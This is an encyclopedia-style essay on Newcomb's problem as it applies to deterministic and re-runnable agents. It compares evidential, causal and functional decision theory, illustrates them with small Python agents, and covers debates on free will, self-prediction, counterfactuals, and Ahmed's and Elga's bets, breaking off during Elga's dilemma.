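# Newcomb's problem for deterministic agents and for minds that can be run again from the same state

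## Newcomb's problem and the agent that can be run again

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A forecaster predicts whether an agent will take one box or two and, depending on the prediction, either puts a million dollars in one of the boxes or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses. Reasoning from what an act causes and reasoning from what it is a sign of nearly always agree, but here they lead to opposite choices. The puzzle gets harder when the agent is deterministic, meaning that its starting state and inputs fix what it will do, and the forecaster makes the prediction by running the same mind from the same state beforehand.

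William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969. In Nozick's version, a being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices (the Predictor) sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the second box, which is called one-boxing, or both boxes, which is called two-boxing. The Predictor puts the million in the second box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. It makes its forecast and then fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

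| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both boxes were opaque in the original problem, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Most later writers make the $1,000 box transparent, which only makes the story easier to tell.

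### The two arguments

The argument for one-boxing is based on what usually happens. An agent who takes only the second box almost certainly gets $1 million. If the agent takes both, the Predictor almost certainly predicted this and left the second box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

The case for two-boxing is that the million is already there or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so decision theorists say that it "dominates" one-boxing.

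Dominance depends on how one draws the columns, though. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner and Nozick, 1974) prints a second table with the same four sums under the headings "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". If the prediction is correct, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000; if it is incorrect, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing $1,001,000. Neither act pays more in both columns. So a two-boxer needs a reason to prefer the first table. The obvious rule is to trust dominance only when the agent's act is no evidence about which column is actual, but that rule would exclude the first table.

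Nozick had considered that rule and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in middle age of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also produces a taste for scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be a sign that S is his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The career is evidence about who the father is but has no influence on it. On this view, an agent can rely on dominance when the choice does not influence the state of the world, and the choice has no influence over a box that the Predictor filled yesterday. Nozick also warned that a clear case cannot settle a hard one until somebody explains why the hard one is hard.

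Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem, 89 said they would take one box and 37 said they would take both. Most of the rest thought the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent. But in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, more chose two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

### What each theory computes

Each argument has grown into a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It scores an act *A* by

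V(*A*) = Σ P(*Sᵢ* | *A*) × u(*A*, *Sᵢ*).

The *Sᵢ* are the possible states of the world, here the two forecasts. P(*Sᵢ* | *A*) is the probability of *Sᵢ* given that the agent does *A*, and u is how much the agent values the outcome, which for simplicity increases linearly with the dollar amount.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. It has several formulas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. Robert Stalnaker proposed one in a letter of 1972:

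U(*A*) = Σ P(*A* > *Sᵢ*) × u(*A*, *Sᵢ*),

where *A* > *Sᵢ* stands for "if the agent were to do *A*, then *Sᵢ* would obtain". Because the act does not cause the forecast, the probability that the forecast would have been one-boxing if the agent took both boxes is simply the probability that it was one-boxing. David Lewis's version of 1981 gets by without such conditionals. It divides the possibilities into hypotheses *Kᵢ* about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's act, and weights them by their plain probabilities: U(*A*) = Σ P(*Kᵢ*) × u(*A*, *Kᵢ*). In Newcomb's problem the two formulas agree.

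Suppose the Predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.99. EDT's sums are then

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

For any other accuracy, one-boxing scores R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

that is, when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A forecaster barely better than a tossed coin is enough. Nozick assumed that at R = 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts it, and notes that anyone who accepts EDT should still one-box there.

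These calculations depend on the Predictor's accuracy for each choice, not just its overall accuracy. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a forecaster who always says "both" is right 99% of the time, but the second box is always empty and the rare one-boxer gets nothing. Neal therefore requires R to be the same among people who take one box and people who take two. Neal also requires that the agent know nothing else that bears on the forecast. If a philosophy student knows that nearly all philosophy students two-box, and learns that the Predictor asked only what she studies, she can work out before choosing that the second box is empty, so she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

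CDT's sums do not contain R at all. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = *q* × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is, because the agent's act doesn't change what is already in the boxes, so *q* is the same in both lines. A more accurate Predictor doesn't help the one-boxer either. For the case where the prediction is certain to be right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on CDT's behalf that the one-boxer is sure to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. This reply depends heavily on the counterfactual "would have".

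Few people follow either formula in every version of the problem. In a 1991 lecture, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick varied the sum in the first box. With R at 0.99, EDT favours leaving that box behind as long as it holds less than $980,000, but few one-boxers are comfortable leaving a certain $900,000. CDT favours taking both boxes even when the first holds only one dollar, and few two-boxers are much more comfortable with that. Nozick concluded that both kinds of reason have some legitimate force and proposed adding the two scores, each with a weight, but did not settle how large the weights should be.

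### An agent in ten lines

Neither formula depends on how the Predictor makes the forecast. Neal distinguishes between a forecaster who uses records of how different categories of people tend to choose and one who simulates a person's thoughts, and argues that only simulation could make the forecasts nearly perfect. Simulation is trivial for a simple enough agent, though it is beyond present technology for human beings.

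A deterministic agent has a starting state, a series of inputs, and an update rule that turns each state and input into exactly one next state. Its choice depends only on the state in which it ends up. A run is one execution of the agent from a given starting state with given inputs. This program is such an agent:

```
def run(seed, leaning, inputs):
    for argument in inputs:
        seed = (5 * seed + 3) % 16
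        coin = 1 if seed >= 8 else -1
        leaning = leaning + argument + coin
    if leaning > 0:
        choice = "one box"
    else:
        choice = "both boxes"
    return choice
```

The starting state is a pair of numbers, `seed` and `leaning`. Each input represents an argument the agent considers, and is positive if the argument favours one-boxing and negative if it favours two-boxing. At every step the agent also simulates a coin toss with a pseudo-random generator, which is arithmetic whose results look random. The generator multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16.

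If the program starts with a seed of 7, a leaning of 0 and the inputs 2, −1 and 1, the seed becomes 6, then 1, then 8, so the coin comes up −1, −1, +1. The leaning goes to 1, then −1, then back to 1, and the program returns "one box".

A second run from the same state must return the same result. Both runs begin in the same state. If they are in the same state before a step, they receive the same input and apply the same rule, so they are in the same state after it. They therefore agree at every step, including the last.

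The coin doesn't change this, as long as whoever copies the agent also copies the seed. With a seed of 4 and everything else unchanged, all three tosses come up −1, the leaning ends at −1, and the program returns "both boxes". Of the sixteen possible seeds, thirteen lead to one-boxing on these inputs and three (4, 9 and 13) to two-boxing. A Predictor who had both the program and the seed could therefore be certain of the choice, but one without the seed could only predict the more likely choice, one-boxing.

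People can toss coins in their heads too. In Neal's example, someone resolves to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The choice seems random to her until she does the sum, but a Predictor who simulated her thoughts would do the same sum and get the same result. Nozick's original rules leave the second box empty for anyone the Predictor expects to choose by a random event. A Predictor who has the seed doesn't need that rule for a mental coin. With a real coin, the Predictor would have to forecast the coin as well as the agent, because the way the coin lands is one of the agent's inputs.

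The original is the run that faces the real boxes and collects the money. The Predictor's run is a run that somebody carries out to forecast the original's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have different designs and send each other no signal. The comparison supports functional decision theory (FDT), a rival to CDT and EDT. Under FDT, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would be best wherever that function runs.

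### Determined, predictable, reproducible

People who discuss the problem often conflate three claims: that the agent's act is determined, that it is predictable, and that one can reproduce it by running the agent again.

An act is determined if the starting state, the inputs and the governing rules allow only that act. This is a fact about the agent, whether or not anyone can use it to predict the act. The program with a seed of 4 was always going to return "both boxes", but a Predictor that didn't know the seed would still have bet on one box. Gardner and Nozick go further and allow that a determined act might be unpredictable even in principle, if no computation can follow the laws that fix it.

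An agent can be predictable without being deterministic. If it follows a truly random device that selects "one box" 99 times in 100, it is highly predictable, even though nothing determines what it will do on a given day. The Predictor also does not need to run a copy of anyone's mind. It can ask people what they study and look up how often people in that field take one box.

Reproducing an act means starting the agent again from the same state, giving it the same inputs, and getting the same act. If this must succeed every time, the act is determined. The act need not have been predictable, because someone who obtains the starting state only after the choice can replay the choice without having forecast it. To use a replay as a forecast, the Predictor must get the state early enough to finish the run before the original agent chooses, and must know in advance what the original will see and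 hear. The need to know these inputs in advance is one reason the second box has to be opaque. If the agent could see inside it, the Predictor would have to decide what to show the agent in the run before knowing whether to put the million in.

A deterministic agent deliberates only once if the Predictor works from statistics. A Predictor who reruns the agent adds a second run that repeats the deliberation step for step. Suppose such a Predictor has copied the ten-line program with its seed of 7, run it, and filled the box. Every run from that state returns "one box". Does such an agent, or a person who is deterministic in the same way, have a choice to make at all? A defender of CDT will insist that the agent would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken both boxes, but what does "if it had" mean when no run from that state takes both? One run determines whether the million goes into the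 box and another collects it, so should the agent treat its choice as a single act in front of a single pair of boxes, or as the choice of every run at once?

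## Whether an agent whose act is determined has a choice to make

Advising an agent to take one box assumes that the agent can follow the advice. The ten-line program always returns "both boxes" when started with a seed of 4, so advising it to do anything else looks pointless.

1. The agent's starting state, its inputs and its governing rules together fix what it will do.
2. If such facts fix an act, that act is the only one possible for the agent.
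3. Deliberation makes sense only between acts that are possible for the agent.
4. So for a deterministic agent the question "one box or two?" is empty.

This argument does not depend on the Predictor. If it works, it applies equally to a person choosing between soup and salad in a deterministic world where nobody predicts anything. Anyone who thinks this person still decides what to eat has to reject one of the premises.

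Some philosophers have accepted the conclusion, at least for Newcomb's problem. Neal reports that J. L. Mackie (1977) called the question of what to do "idle" if the agent's earlier character determines the choice. Mackie softened this for cases where the determination is less rigid and the Predictor therefore imperfect. Richard Jeffrey, the main architect of EDT, also came to doubt that people who face Newcomb's problem are making a decision. As Joyce recounts in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Jeffrey thought such people are too sure of the correlation between their acts and the state of the world to regard their choices as causes of what they get, so they can't see themselves as choosing freely.

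John Pollock argued in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010) that neither of the standard arguments is complete until one considers how the Predictor makes its forecast. The method affects how doubtful it seems that the agent has a choice. Any one student could be an exception to a forecast based on statistics about philosophy students, but an agent cannot be an exception to a forecast based on its complete state and rules, so it can seem forced to take one box, or forced to take both.

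The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees prediction as more of a threat to free will than determinism. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he holds that an agent can have free will only if no outside observer could predict it completely, even in terms of probabilities. He regards it as an open empirical question whether human brains meet this condition. The ten-line program fails it as soon as somebody else has the seed. But the program still has to work through its inputs to get a result, so it may have a choice to make even if it has no free will in Aaronson's sense.

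### Able to do otherwise

The consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen made famous, is the best support for the claim that a determined act is the only possible one. If determinism is true, an agent's acts follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. The agent has no say over the past or the laws, and so has no say over the acts that follow from them. For the program, the seed and the update rule take the place of the past and the laws.

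Compatibilists, who think free action is possible in a deterministic world, reply that this misunderstands what it means to be able to do something. According to an old version of the reply, a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this view from David Hume through G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer to its critics John Austin and Keith Lehrer. Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say she is able to take one. Sekatskaya and Schurz add that refuting some versions of this conditional analysis doesn't show that determinism rules out ability.

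David Lewis argued in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that a person can be able to act otherwise even if the past and the laws determined her act. Suppose they determined that a judge would put her hand down on her desk. If she had raised it instead, the past would have been different or events would have departed from a law, and it sounds incredible that she has power over either. Lewis replied that she doesn't need such power. She was able to raise her hand, and if she had, some small event in her brain beforehand would have departed from a law. To be able to *break* a law, she would have to be able to do something that was itself the departure or caused it, like throwing a stone faster than light, and Lewis denied that anyone can do that. According to Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, a parallel distinction between two senses of "unavoidable" is now the core of the main compatibilist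 response to the consequence argument.

On this reading, someone who says the program is able to take one box when its seed is 4 is not saying that it has power over its seed. The claim implies only that something before the act would have been different if the program had taken one box, without specifying what.

Lewis later sketched a more direct account in an outline that he left among his papers when he died in 2001. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain that on this account an agent is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to its doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer" of the act. On a natural reading of "robust", the ten-line program has no obstacle to one-boxing, but a broken copy that returns "both boxes" whatever its leaning does have one. With a seed of 4 and the inputs 2, −1 and 1, both programs return "both boxes". If the last argument for one-boxing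 is stronger, 3 instead of 1, the working program's leaning ends at +1 and it returns "one box", while the broken program still returns "both boxes". The working program two-boxed in the first case because of how the arguments and the simulated tosses added up. The no-choice argument treats both programs as forced, but that word fits only the broken one well.

*Breakin' the Law* accepts that a reply like Lewis's answers the consequence argument, but defends another argument against compatibilism, "No Opportunity+", on which determinism deprives people of the control over their acts that freedom requires. That may matter a great deal for whether anybody deserves blame. But Newcomb's problem is only about which act is best, and good arguments about that are useful to an agent that would act differently if it met better ones, whether or not it deserves credit for following them.

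### Open as far as the agent knows

One can also grant that only one act is possible but deny that deliberation requires more than one. Somebody who has lost her keys may search both pockets of her coat because she doesn't know which pocket they are in, although they can be in only one. Tomis Kapitan (1986) defended a similar view, on which a deliberator has to presume that each option is open relative to what she believes, but needn't suppose that her act has no sufficient causes.

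Van Inwagen thinks this is too weak. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) he holds that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows by doing so that she believes she can do either. He imagines someone in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but not which one. She can deliberate about which door to try but not about which to leave by, even though, for all she knows, she might leave by either.

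Derk Pereboom (2008) deals with such cases by adding a condition. A rational deliberator must not be certain which option she will take, and must also believe of each option that she would carry it out if she judged it best. The person in the room fails the added condition, because she knows that if she decides to leave by the locked door, she will stay in the room. A deterministic agent in front of two boxes can meet it, because its act follows from whichever decision it reaches. The two-door case therefore doesn't show that a deliberator needs the stronger belief van Inwagen requires, since Pereboom's weaker one explains the case equally well.

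Writers who agree that openness depends on what the agent knows disagree about where that openness comes from. Jenann Ismael (2012) argues that it arises because making a decision makes the agent's belief about that decision true, so the agent may form the belief without waiting for evidence. Alison Fernandes (2016) objects that this kind of explanation assumes the apparent freedom it is supposed to explain. She prefers the simpler idea that, while an agent deliberates, its evidence doesn't settle what it will decide. Her version is easier to apply to a program, which hasn't computed its result when it is halfway through its inputs. If the program could represent that it is deterministic, it could infer that there is a single result, but not which one.

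### The moves a chess program rejects

The argument so far leaves it unclear what deliberation contributes if the result is certain anyway. Suppose a deterministic chess program looks one move and one reply ahead, counts material in pawns, and has two captures to compare. Taking a pawn with its queen scores −8, because it gains 1 but then loses the queen, worth 9, to a rook. Taking an undefended knight with its bishop scores +3. The program takes the knight, and will do so every time it runs from this position.

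The program never captures the pawn with its queen, but it calculates that doing so would score −8, and that calculation is one of the causes of the move it makes. If no rook guarded the pawn and another pawn guarded the knight, the queen's capture would score +1. The bishop's would score 0, because the program would lose the bishop in return for a knight of the same value. The program would therefore take the pawn. The position determines the move only through this comparison of scores. Suppose somebody deleted the comparison, so that the program played the first capture on its list. In the original position, it would then lose its queen if the queen's capture came first.

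A chess program compares the moves that the rules allow, including those it won't make. If it had to rule out every move it wasn't going to make before comparing them, it would have to choose a move before it could compare any.

A chess program selects one of several legal moves because of what it calculates each would lead to, and this is the part of choosing that decision theory describes. Some people will say choosing also requires something more, such as awareness or caring about the game. The program may well lack both, but determinism isn't the reason, since tossing a real coin before every move wouldn't give it either.

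The rook in the chess example guards the pawn whichever capture the program picks, but in Newcomb's problem, if a Predictor has run the same agent, the contents of the box depend on what that agent returns. To score the act it will reject, the agent has to work out what the box would have held if it had chosen that act, and it has no equivalent of the chessboard where it could look this up.

### Predicting one's own choice

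If options have to be open as far as the agent knows, that limits what the agent may believe about which one it will take. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that other people may assign probabilities to what an agent will do, but the agent shouldn't do so while deliberating. Levi (2007) defends a weak and a strong version of this thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The weak thesis, which is close to Pereboom's requirement of uncertainty, is that an agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, so that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. The strong thesis is that the agent should assign no probabilities to its options at all. Most of the dispute is about the strong thesis.

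Levi argues for it with bets. Suppose an agent prefers one-boxing and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes one box. Whether she does is up to her, so she can buy the bet for $99, take one box as she already wanted to, and gain a dollar. She can profit in the same way at any price below $100, so her fair betting rate is 1. If probabilities are fair betting rates, she is certain that she will take one box. Two-boxing is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it is no longer an option. Only the options she judges best remain, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent can assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing.

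Wolfgang Spohn (1977) argued that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts are useless to her in deciding what to do. She ranks her acts by what she thinks would result from each and how much she would like that result, and the probability that she will perform an act doesn't affect how she ranks it.

In reply to the betting argument, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) argued that an agent may be willing to buy the bet and take one box as a package, but still be wary of the bet on its own, since she might buy it and then take both boxes. Levi answered that the package counts as an option only if she is sure she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she considers the bet apart from her choice, she is no longer deliberating.

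Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, attacks the link between probabilities and bets. A person may be nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet changes the probability of the event, and a bet on one's own choice can do the same, so it is a poor measure of what one believed beforehand. Hájek also points out that an agent can be certain that she will choose rationally and still have to find out which choice is rational. That seems right, and it fits the chess program, which is bound to play the move with the highest score but doesn't have the scores until it finishes its search.

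A ban on self-prediction would also affect beliefs about other things. Hájek imagines having a twin who will choose exactly as he does. If he may not assign a probability to his own choice, he may not assign one to the twin's choice either. The Predictor's run is such a twin, and what it returns decides what goes into the box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that she will take one box, and R the Predictor's accuracy for either choice. Her probability that the million is in the box is then

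*q* = R × *p* + (1 − R) × (1 − *p*).

Unless R is exactly one half, any value for *q* fixes a value for *p*. With R at 0.99, for example, *p* is 0.5 if *q* is 0.5, and 0.9 if *q* is 0.892. So an agent who isn't allowed a value for *p* isn't allowed one for *q* either, and she can't calculate CDT's expected values, because both contain *q*. This matters little in Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours two-boxing whatever *q* is. But in a problem where the best act depends on *q*, she couldn't use CDT to choose.

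James Joyce is more positive about self-prediction. He thinks an agent's own volition is better evidence of what she will do than any record of how similar people behave. He argues against Jeffrey that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations. On this view, she is free to believe what she likes about what she will do, and so can see herself as choosing. This helps less against a Predictor who runs the same mind. The Predictor's run formed the same intention and the same belief, so any evidence the agent creates about her own act is also evidence about the forecast.

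Philosophers disagree about how closely deciding and predicting are related. Ratoff (2024) defends the extreme view that practical reasoning is just predicting, from evidence, what one is going to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that both give a person a view of her own future, but that a decision bases this view on her reasons for acting and a prediction bases it on evidence of what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts through a chip in her brain tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will go, but she hasn't decided to. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes a more moderate position, on which people may use predictions of their own conduct in deliberation, but only in a limited role.

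### An agent that defies its forecast

Deliberation can defeat one kind of prediction completely. This agent learns the forecast and does the opposite:

```
def contrarian(forecast):
    if forecast == "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
```

Nobody can show this agent a correct forecast. It takes both boxes if the forecaster shows it "one box" and one box if shown "both boxes", and there are no other forecasts to show. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a perfect copy of the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims more generally that a free agent will not always be predictable, even to somebody who has full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random.

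For the contrarian, though, the limit applies only to what a forecaster can truthfully announce. The forecaster knows exactly how this agent will respond to each forecast, but no forecast will still be correct once the agent has seen it. The contrarian is as deterministic as an agent that ignores forecasts, for which exactly one forecast stays correct, and an agent that always obeys them, for which two do.

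Keeping the forecast secret solves the problem. A forecast sealed in an envelope isn't one of the agent's inputs, so the forecaster can run the agent with the input it will actually get and write down what it does. This works even if the forecaster shows the agent something false. If the forecaster shows the contrarian "one box", it can still correctly write "both boxes" and seal the envelope.

In Newcomb's problem the opaque box hides the prediction, as the envelope does. If the box is transparent, the agent can see what was predicted. Neal notes that no Predictor can then be right about someone who takes both boxes if the million is there and only the transparent box if it is empty. If someone does the reverse, the Predictor is right whatever it predicts.

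An agent might also try to forecast its own act in order to defy the forecast. If it runs a complete copy of itself to do this, the copy must run another copy, and the process never ends. Agents that look for proofs about their own output face a related difficulty. Being determined therefore does not enable an agent to know its own act in advance, and an agent that cannot know this can still deliberate in the way Kapitan and Pereboom describe.

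### Whether the decision came before the prediction

Spohn's later work suggests that the agent does decide, but earlier than it seems. After decades as an "ardent two-boxer", Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

The argument relies on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this, so she can't sincerely intend to. Spohn therefore distinguishes the act from the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If she decides before midnight to drink and refuses to reconsider, her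 decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Judged by these effects, it is a good decision, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells (1982) had attributed the match between act and forecast to an unknown common cause that influences the agent's decision, and concluded that an agent aware of her own state of mind should still take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause. CDT then gives the two decisions the same expected values that EDT gives the two acts, so deciding to take one box has a much higher expected value. Spohn gets this result without backward causation and without treating mere evidence as a reason to act. He compares two cases: if smoking is harmless and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire gains nothing by abstaining,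 but if the desire itself causes cancer, she should not have the desire.

The obvious objection is that the agent decides in front of the boxes, after the Predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation only shows her this. Similarly, most people have a fixed opinion on whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people do reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions. In his version of the problem, the participants have ample time to do so after the Predictor has filled the boxes.

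A Predictor who has copied a deterministic agent's whole state can predict its choice even if the agent reconsiders. With a seed of 7, the ten-line program leans towards two-boxing after the second argument, then changes again and one-boxes. A scanner that read its leaning just before that last change would wrongly predict two-boxing, but a Predictor who runs the program to the end reproduces the change and predicts correctly.

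But that doesn't vindicate Spohn, because the state that the Predictor copied contains no commitment to either act. It has a leaning of 0, with a seed and a rule that will produce a choice once the program has gone through the arguments. This starting state is the common cause of the forecast and the act, and the decision in front of the boxes is one of its effects. That fits Eells's account better than Spohn's. Spohn's calculation requires this decision to take place before the Predictor fills the box, but the decision that took place then was the one in the Predictor's run, which was exactly like it.

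## What would have happened if a determined agent had acted otherwise

CDT scores each act by what would happen if the agent did it. The agent will do only one of these acts, so every other score depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) explains why counterfactuals are a problem for a deterministic agent. If a woman raises her arm, this may be evidence that her twin raised an arm in a similar problem yesterday. CDT holds the twin's act fixed when comparing her options, because she has no causal control over it. CDT should hold the laws of nature fixed for the same reason. But deterministic laws and the past together allow only the act she actually does, so any other act would require the laws or the past to be different.

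The ten-line program illustrates both possibilities. With a seed of 4 and the same inputs as before, all three simulated tosses come up −1 and it returns "both boxes". It would have returned "one box" if the last toss had broken the generator's rule and come up +1, with everything before that toss unchanged. It would also have returned "one box" if it had started with a seed of 7 and followed the rule throughout, but then its seed would have been different at every step. The generator never turns two different seeds into the same one, so if the seeds differ at any step, they must have differed from the start.

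Suppose the Predictor has copied the program with its seed of 4, run the copy, and left the second box empty. If the original's last toss had then broken the rule, the program would have taken only the empty box and got nothing, instead of the $1,000 it gets by taking both. If the seed had been 7, the Predictor would have copied that seed, its run would have returned "one box", and the program would have got $1 million. A two-boxer who says the program would have done worse by one-boxing is therefore relying on the case in which the toss breaks the rule.

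### A small miracle or a different past

Causal decision theorists mostly follow David Lewis's 1979 account. To work out what would have happened if a woman had raised her hand, they imagine a world that matches the actual one until shortly before the act. Then a small event breaks the actual laws just enough to make her raise her hand, and everything afterwards follows those laws again. Lewis called this violation a miracle.

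In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells an example from Frank Jackson that shows why we should hold the past fixed when we suppose that someone had acted otherwise. Fred teeters on the edge of a high roof, then steps down without jumping. One onlooker says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would only have jumped if there had been a net, so he would have lived. The second onlooker is "backtracking", or reasoning from the jump to what must have led up to it. Lewis argued that backtracking doesn't reveal what an act causes, and CDT evaluates acts by what they cause.

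Cian Dorr objects to Lewis's account with the example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a deterministic law, L, against a critic who thinks L has isolated exceptions. L is true, but Lewis's account has the unacceptable consequence that if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake.

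Dorr holds that if someone had brought the water, the laws would still have held without exception and large-scale history would have been the same, but its microscopic details would have been different all the way back. He thinks this is harmless, because people care about what the laws are and hardly ever about the exact arrangement of atoms long ago. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, still consider it a drawback, because it sounds wrong to say that if someone had dropped a cup, the early universe would have been different.

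### Ahmed's two bets

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, constructed bets from these oddities. In the bet on the laws, a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She can endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true, so clearly she should endorse it.

CDT, combined with Lewis's account of miracles, permits her to deny L. Suppose that she would say something true if she endorsed L. If she does endorse it, L is true, and L and the past together determine that she endorses it. If she had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial true.

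Now suppose she actually denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. In the imagined world where she endorses L, the past is the same as in the actual world and L holds without exception. If L were also true in the actual world, the same past would have made her endorse it. She didn't, so L is actually false and her denial is true.

So whenever an endorsement of L would be true, a denial would be true too. However good her evidence for L is, a denial is therefore at least as likely to be true as an endorsement. McNamara adds that CDT requires her to deny L if she gives any positive probability to L being false regardless of what she does.

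Dorr's account avoids this result, because it implies that L would still have been true if she had acted otherwise. But Williamson and Sandgren construct a parallel case in which a determinist has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state. If the past would have been different had she acted otherwise, she can use the same argument to deny that the universe was ever in that state. They conclude that a theory of counterfactuals may suit ordinary speech but be unsuitable for making decisions.

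Ahmed's bet on the past is closer to Newcomb's problem. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a version in which a determinist called Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this beforehand, so EDT recommends Bet 2. But P is about yesterday, so CDT uses the same probability, *p*, for both bets. Under CDT, Bet 1 then has an expected value of 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 has an expected value of *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10 dollars. Bet 1 comes out $9 higher for any value of *p*, just as two-boxing always comes out $1,000 higher in Newcomb's problem. In *Decision,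 Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one isn't taking that very bet.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that a very wide range of theories cannot let an agent bet sensibly on the laws and also take both boxes. This limits what a causal decision theorist can hope to gain from a better account of counterfactuals.

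Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent considers more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. H is only about the past, and it can be true even if D is false. The agent is certain that nothing she does now causally influences D or H. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and Elga considers what she should do as the prizes change and her beliefs stay the same.

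In the first problem, she wins a prize worth *k* by raising her hand if D is true, or by keeping it down if D is false.

| Bet 1 | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | *k* | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 0 | *k* |

The second is a Newcomb problem in which H being true corresponds to the box being full. The agent gets *m* (say, a million dollars) if H is true, and *t* (say, a thousand) if she keeps her hand down.

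| Bet 2 | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | *m* | 0 |
| Keep hand down | *m* + *t* | *t* |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in Bet 1. In Bet 2, a two-boxer should want her to keep her hand down, because that gets her *t* more whether or not H is true.

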